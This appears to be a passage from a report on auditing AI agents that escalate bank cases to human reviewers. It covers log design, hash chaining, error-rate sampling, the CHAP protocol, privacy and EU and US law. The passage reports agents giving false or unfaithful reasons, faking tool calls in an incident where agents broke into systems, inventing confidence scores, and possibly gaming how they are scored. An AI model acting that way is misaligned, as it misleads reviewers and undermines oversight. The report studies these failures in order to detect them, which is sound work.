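The three accounts show that deployed agents have produced false reports of the kinds that matter in a handoff. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody has counted the accurate reports. Dramatic failures are also more likely to become public than a ticket that wasted ten minutes of a reviewer's time. The hospital studies do have the necessary totals, such as 108,019 visits, but they concern people who read nurses' notes or listen to colleagues, so their rates can't be meaningfully combined with the agent incidents.

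No company or public body appears to publish how often its agents' reasons for escalating are correct. Companies often disclose little even on broader questions. Cuadros and Maiga cite a 2025 index of 30 commercially deployed agents, 25 of which had no published description of their safety.

A bank could estimate, at moderate cost, how often its own agent gives a correct reason. If about 90% of the reasons are correct, a random sample of roughly 385 escalations would put the estimate within 3 percentage points of the true figure. Investigators would have to work out what was wrong with each case before seeing the agent's reason, which could otherwise influence them as the nurses' notes may have influenced the doctors. They would also have to follow the cases long enough to hear from customers who had lost money. The sample has to include transfers that reviewers released, because a sample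 of confirmed frauds would leave out the £4,800 transfer.

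## Audit logs and handoff records: what they must contain and what the law requires

Investigators can't judge an agent's reasons from the agent's own messages. In the Cincinnati case, it took logs and files to show that the agent's report of a failed installation was wrong.

Some designers nevertheless treat the agent's reasoning as the audit record. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent consult written rules before each consequential action and then proceed, correct itself or escalate. They compare the log of its reasoning to a person's memory of why they made a decision. Such a log can describe how the agent applied a rule, which a list of tool calls can't. But in the hint experiments, models often left out the input that had changed their answer. Bandara and colleagues also acknowledge that planted text can manipulate an agent that reads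 it, and a manipulated agent could write a reassuring reason for a harmful action. The reasoning is worth keeping as evidence of what the model wrote, but other software has to record what happened.

### What the harness writes and what the model writes

For each tool call, the harness should record the tool, the arguments, the full response including any error, and the time. When a fixed rule stops an action, the harness should also record the rule, its version and the values it compared. The version matters because the bank may change the rule before anyone investigates.

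The model's stated reason, its summary of the case, its confidence and any claim to have checked something belong in separate entries labelled as the model's text. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log that records tool calls, tool results, the chain of thought and the agent's replies as different kinds of event. The log also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that actually ran, which would help if a change of model had altered how often the agent escalates. The paper doesn't report how the design performs in use.

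This separation fails if the model's text is enough to log a tool call. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. The review found faked tool calls ("tool-call spoofing") in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The harness should therefore record a tool call only when it has run one, and store the log where the agent can't change it.

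An action is consequential if it changes something that other people rely on or can't easily reverse. For a bank's agent, that includes:

- moving, holding or releasing money
- changing or deleting a customer's records
- sending a message to anyone outside the bank
- changing permissions, limits or installed software
- promising a customer something, such as a refund
- escalating a case, closing it or reporting it as finished

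*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, similarly recommends the strictest approval for payments, data deletion and external messages, and lets an agent read data without approval. Lookups still belong in the log when a consequential action depends on them, because a failed or missing lookup may explain why the agent gave a wrong reason.

AWS also advises against letting a language model rate an action's risk if it has read the same untrusted material as the agent, because an attacker could use that material to get a low rating. The final decision should follow fixed rules. This also makes reasons easier to check, since the harness can record exactly which rule stopped an action but can't record why a model stopped one.

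### The bank transfer in seven lines

Here is how the £4,800 transfer might appear in a log. The entries are invented.

| Line | Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41:02 | Harness | Customer requests transfer of £4,800 to payee 317 |
| 2 | 10:41:03 | Harness | Tool call: customer profile. Response: copy dated 3 March, daily limit £4,000 |
| 3 | 10:41:04 | Harness | Tool call: payee 317. Response: account number changed today at 09:12 |
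| 4 | 10:41:04 | Harness | Limit rule: £4,800 compared with current limit of £6,000. Not triggered |
| 5 | 10:41:05 | Harness | New-details rule: triggered by line 3. Transfer held |
| 6 | 10:41:09 | Model | "Held because the amount exceeds the customer's daily limit." |
| 7 | 11:26:40 | Harness | Reviewer 12 releases transfer. Pages opened: customer limit |

The reason in line 6 is unfaithful, because line 5 records a different trigger. It is also false, because line 4 shows that the amount was within the current limit. Even a simple check could have flagged the ticket for citing the limit when the limit rule had not been triggered.

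Line 2 shows that the agent had read an old copy of the profile with a limit of £4,000, which may be where the mistake came from. The log proves that the model received this figure but not that it relied on it. Line 7 shows that the reviewer responded to the false reason by opening the page on the limit and never looking at the payee.

The link from line 5 to line 3 is essential. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can settle a yes-or-no question about events only if it records what kind of events they were and how they were related. Without the link, the log would show two lookups followed by a hold. An investigator could suspect that the new account number caused the hold but could not establish it.

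Janssen gives the example of two agents in one company, one with permission to read confidential documents about a deal and the other with permission to write to a trading desk. A list of their actions would show nothing improper, even if information from the documents had reached the desk. Janssen plans to give three panels of experts the same cases with different amounts of information in the logs, but has not reported results.

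The bank's log would be less decisive if the model itself had chosen to hold the transfer. Line 5 would then read "Model requests hold. No rule triggered." That entry would still disprove the claim about the limit, but the bank would need a paired test to find out why the model requested the hold.

### A handoff record that points to the fraud

The harness could have built most of the reviewer's ticket from the same log.

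| Field | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harness | New-details rule: payee's account number changed less than 24 hours before the transfer |
| Evidence | Harness | Old number ends 2208, new number ends 7731, changed today at 09:12 (link to line 3) |
| Actions taken | Harness | Transfer held at 10:41. No money has left the account. No one has contacted the customer or payee |
| Not verified | Harness | No record that anyone has confirmed the new number with the payee |
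| Request | Harness | Ring the payee on a number that was on file before today. Release the transfer only if they confirm the change. Otherwise keep the hold |
| Agent's comment | Model | "The amount exceeds the customer's daily limit." *Automatic check: the limit rule was not triggered* |

The reviewer can compare the two account numbers in seconds. In the maze experiments, checks that took little effort reduced overreliance. The request also includes a contingency plan, as I-PASS handoffs between doctors do. The agent's comment comes last so that the reviewer sees the evidence before reading what the agent thinks the problem is.

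The harness can fill in the "not verified" field from a short checklist attached to each rule. For new account details, the checklist includes a phone call to the payee. If the log contains no such call, the harness records that in the field. Having the model fill in this field would be risky, because the ImpasseBench tickets were weakest in describing what the agent had done and verified.

Both the trigger field and the agent's comment should allow "cause unknown". Requiring a reason encourages the model to invent one, just as requiring an entry in a confidence field could. If the model holds a transfer on its own judgement, the trigger field could read "No rule triggered. The agent requested a review. Cause unknown." The reviewer would still get the evidence, the actions taken and the list of unverified facts.

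An agent could overuse "cause unknown", and experiments have had mixed results on whether people do better or worse when a case arrives without an explanation. Developers also have to be careful about how they score the agent. If they penalize every wrong reason but never "cause unknown", the agent may stop giving reasons altogether. Penalizing "cause unknown" may lead it to invent reasons again.

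AWS advises that the system save the full evidence before it notifies the reviewer, so that the links work, and that it normally keep the action blocked if nobody answers in time. Both steps would make the record more dependable.

hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate sessions with human handoffs?* (2025), a practitioner's guide, recommends continuing the record after the handoff. It should include how long the case waited, what the person did, how the case ended and whether the person had enough context. The reviewer's own opinion can't settle the last of these. The bank's reviewer would probably have said yes, so the bank also has to add any later report of fraud to the original record.

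No experiment has tested this form. The argument for it is based on studies of its separate parts, so a bank should try it on closed cases before relying on it.

### Protecting the log from later changes

Someone at the bank could edit line 6 after the customer reported the loss, to make the agent's reason look correct. Hash chaining can reveal that edit. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always produces the same code, but changing one character produces a completely different one. With a modern function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a code.

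The chain works as follows, with invented four-character codes in place of the much longer real ones:

1. The harness writes line 1 and calculates its code, a41c.
2. It attaches a41c to line 2 and calculates a code for the two together, 7be0.
3. It attaches 7be0 to line 3 and continues in the same way, so each code depends on every earlier line.
4. An auditor later recalculates all the codes and compares them with the stored ones.

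If someone has rewritten line 6, its recalculated code won't match the one attached to line 7. They could hide this by recalculating every code from line 6 onwards, which takes a computer almost no time. The bank therefore has to send the latest code regularly to an outside organisation. If that organisation received a code at noon, changing the morning's entries afterwards would produce a chain that doesn't match it. The outside copy also reveals lines deleted from the end, which the chain alone can't do because lines 1 to 5 still form a valid chain without lines 6 and 7.

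None of this makes an entry true. The reason in line 6 was false when the harness stored it, and the chain preserves it exactly. Kainan and Hershman likewise note that a digital signature identifies who produced a record but doesn't show that the record is true or complete.

A hash chain also doesn't reveal events that were never logged. In Wu's case of the exhausted free quota, it would only have protected an alert that didn't state its cause. A bank can look for missing entries by comparing the log with another system's records. If the payments ledger shows that the agent released 5,212 transfers and the log shows 5,209, someone has to account for the other three.

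### Measuring how many reasons are wrong

Once the log is reliable, the bank can use it to audit the agent's reasons. Suppose investigators draw 200 escalations at random, diagnose each one before reading the agent's reason, and find 12 wrong reasons. The error rate in the sample is 6%.

Another random sample would probably give a slightly different rate. Wilson's formula for a 95% interval, which works well when errors are rare, is:

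(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.06, n is 200 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. If the bank escalates 10,000 cases a year, that corresponds to about 350 to 1,020 wrong reasons.

A sample of this size can't detect small changes. If investigators found 20 wrong reasons among another 200 cases in the next quarter, the rate would have risen to 10%. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 9, so the agent might not have got worse. The interval also doesn't account for mistakes by the investigators. To estimate those, the bank could have two people grade some of the cases independently.

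The investigators should record separately whether each reason was true, identified what needed attention, and matched the logged trigger. They should also note which pages the reviewer opened and how the case ended. Where a fixed rule caused the escalation, software can help compare the trigger with the stated reason in every case, not just the sample. Twelve wrong reasons are too few to estimate how often reviewers are misled, but they can show how it happens.

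Cases the agent did not escalate also need to be sampled, because they contain no stated reason and grading reasons therefore misses them. An agent could lower its rate of wrong reasons by escalating only cases that are easy to explain and releasing the rest. Suppose it releases 48,000 transfers a year, and investigators check 300 of them and find no fraud. When a sample of n cases contains no fraud, the 95% upper confidence limit for the true rate is roughly 3/n, which here is 1%, so as many as 480 fraudulent transfers a year could be getting through.

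The bank would learn more from the same number of checks if it drew extra cases from transfers with warning signs, such as new account details. It would then have to give those cases less weight when calculating the overall rate.

### CHAP and other published designs

CHAP, the draft protocol by Shahid and colleagues, covers more of the handoff than the other designs discussed here. A service called the Coordinator receives messages from people and agents, checks them against the rules of a shared workspace, and adds the accepted ones to a log that nobody is supposed to edit. Each entry can include the previous entry's hash. Participants can optionally sign their messages so that the Coordinator can't forge them, and the system can optionally register entries with an outside service. A minimal installation may have only an ordered log.

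The protocol also records what the reviewer did. A reviewer who changes an agent's output can give a reason, add tags and mark whether they refined the agent's decision or replaced it. If the bank recorded its reviewers' decisions this way, it could search for holds that were triggered by the new-details rule but released with the reason "the limit has been raised". A cluster of such cases would suggest that the agent's reasons were misdirecting reviewers.

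When a rule sends work for review, CHAP can record which policy applied and which values it used, much like the harness-written trigger in the bank's ticket. But one of those values may be a confidence score reported by the model. In an example policy for routine work, a score below 0.70 leads to a full review, while a score of 0.85 or more may mean no review. Shahid and colleagues leave it to each company to make sure the scores are accurate. If the model invents its score, the log will show that the rule worked correctly even though the score was meaningless.

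According to the CHAP paper, the protocol does not protect against an agent that invents a citation or a person who approves work without reading it. Two versions of the software pass the same technical tests, but the protocol still needs trials in real workplaces.

Kainan and Hershman focus on linking each piece of finished work to the agent sessions that produced it. Their signed statement names the person accountable for the work and can name its reviewers, but it has no specific field for why an agent escalated. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures in how people and AI systems divide their work. It proposes recording who had authority at each stage, whether oversight took place, how misunderstandings were repaired and who made the final decision. For the bank, such a log would show when responsibility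 passed to the reviewer, but it could record the handoff accurately and still contain a false reason for it.

### The privacy cost of full logs

A log detailed enough to check an agent's reasons contains a lot of personal data, which may include a customer's payments and messages, a payee's account number, and a minute-by-minute record of a reviewer's work. European data protection law gives people the right to have their data erased in some circumstances, which conflicts with a log that nobody may edit. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that CHAP has not solved this problem.

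They recommend storing sensitive documents elsewhere and putting only a link and a hash in the log. The bank can then delete a document without breaking the chain. However, a plain hash doesn't protect short data. A British account number has eight digits, so anyone could hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value before hashing and deleting that value along with the data. Once both are deleted, investigators can no longer check what the agent saw, so the bank should keep them for as long as fraud usually takes to come to light.

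*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) notes that identifying individuals in logs could conflict with data privacy. It describes a company that set up logging for its AI system in about 32 hours of staff time. The company's log identified the customer organisation but not the individual overseer. A bank investigating misleading reasons needs to know what each reviewer opened, but it could replace names with codes and restrict who can match codes to names.

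The problem grows when several companies run parts of the same process. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the companies have no shared way to combine their evidence, which makes it harder to trace a breach or answer a person's request for their data.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act applies its main rules on logs and human oversight to "high-risk" systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include systems, listed in Annex III, that assess creditworthiness, help with recruitment, or price life and health insurance. An agent that assesses loan applicants would probably be covered. The agent that holds transfers probably would not, because the creditworthiness entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

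The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500 notes that these dates are fixed. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

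| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12: logging | Provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14: human oversight | Mainly the provider | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of overreliance, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
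| 19: log retention | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26: use | Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that financial institutions acting as providers must keep these logs with the other records they keep under financial services law. Authorities can ask providers for access to the logs.

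These articles mainly protect people whom a high-risk system could harm. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the logs help companies and authorities find out what went wrong. The reviewer benefits indirectly, by getting a system that people can understand and stop.

None of the four articles expressly requires the reason given to a reviewer to be true or to identify what triggered the handoff. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the purposes of logs but lists their contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their physical features. That list covers the time of use, the database, the matching data and the people who verified the result.

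Janssen argues that Article 14 is a stronger basis than Article 12 for requiring informative records. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" the system's output, and a stated reason is arguably part of that output. If so, a provider whose agent often gave false reasons might struggle to show that its system met the requirement. The argument rests on general wording, and a court or regulator could read the article more narrowly.

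Technical standards may eventually make the duty more specific. Companies that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the matching requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. Until the rest are ready, a bank has to decide for itself what a sufficient log contains.

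### Reasons under US credit law

US credit law comes closer to requiring a correct reason, but it protects the applicant, not the reviewer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

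The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, said in a 2022 circular that lenders using complex algorithms must still meet this requirement. Such guidance can change quickly, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself and does not depend on guidance. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed amendments to Regulation B, but they dealt with other matters, including how to define discrimination.

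The applicant's letter can be accurate even when the agent gave the reviewer a false reason. Suppose a lender's agent escalates an application because the credit history is short, but tells the reviewer that the applicant's income is too low. The reviewer checks the income, agrees and refuses the loan. According to the commentary, when a person judges an application, the reasons in the letter must relate to the factors that person actually reviewed. The letter could therefore accurately give income as the reason for the refusal.

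If the lender's scoring system had already rejected the application and the reviewer had only confirmed it, the letter would instead have to give the factors that lowered the score. If the lender copied "income too low" from the agent's ticket, it could break the law. To write an accurate letter, the lender has to know whether the score or the reviewer decided the case, and it can't learn that from the agent's stated reason.
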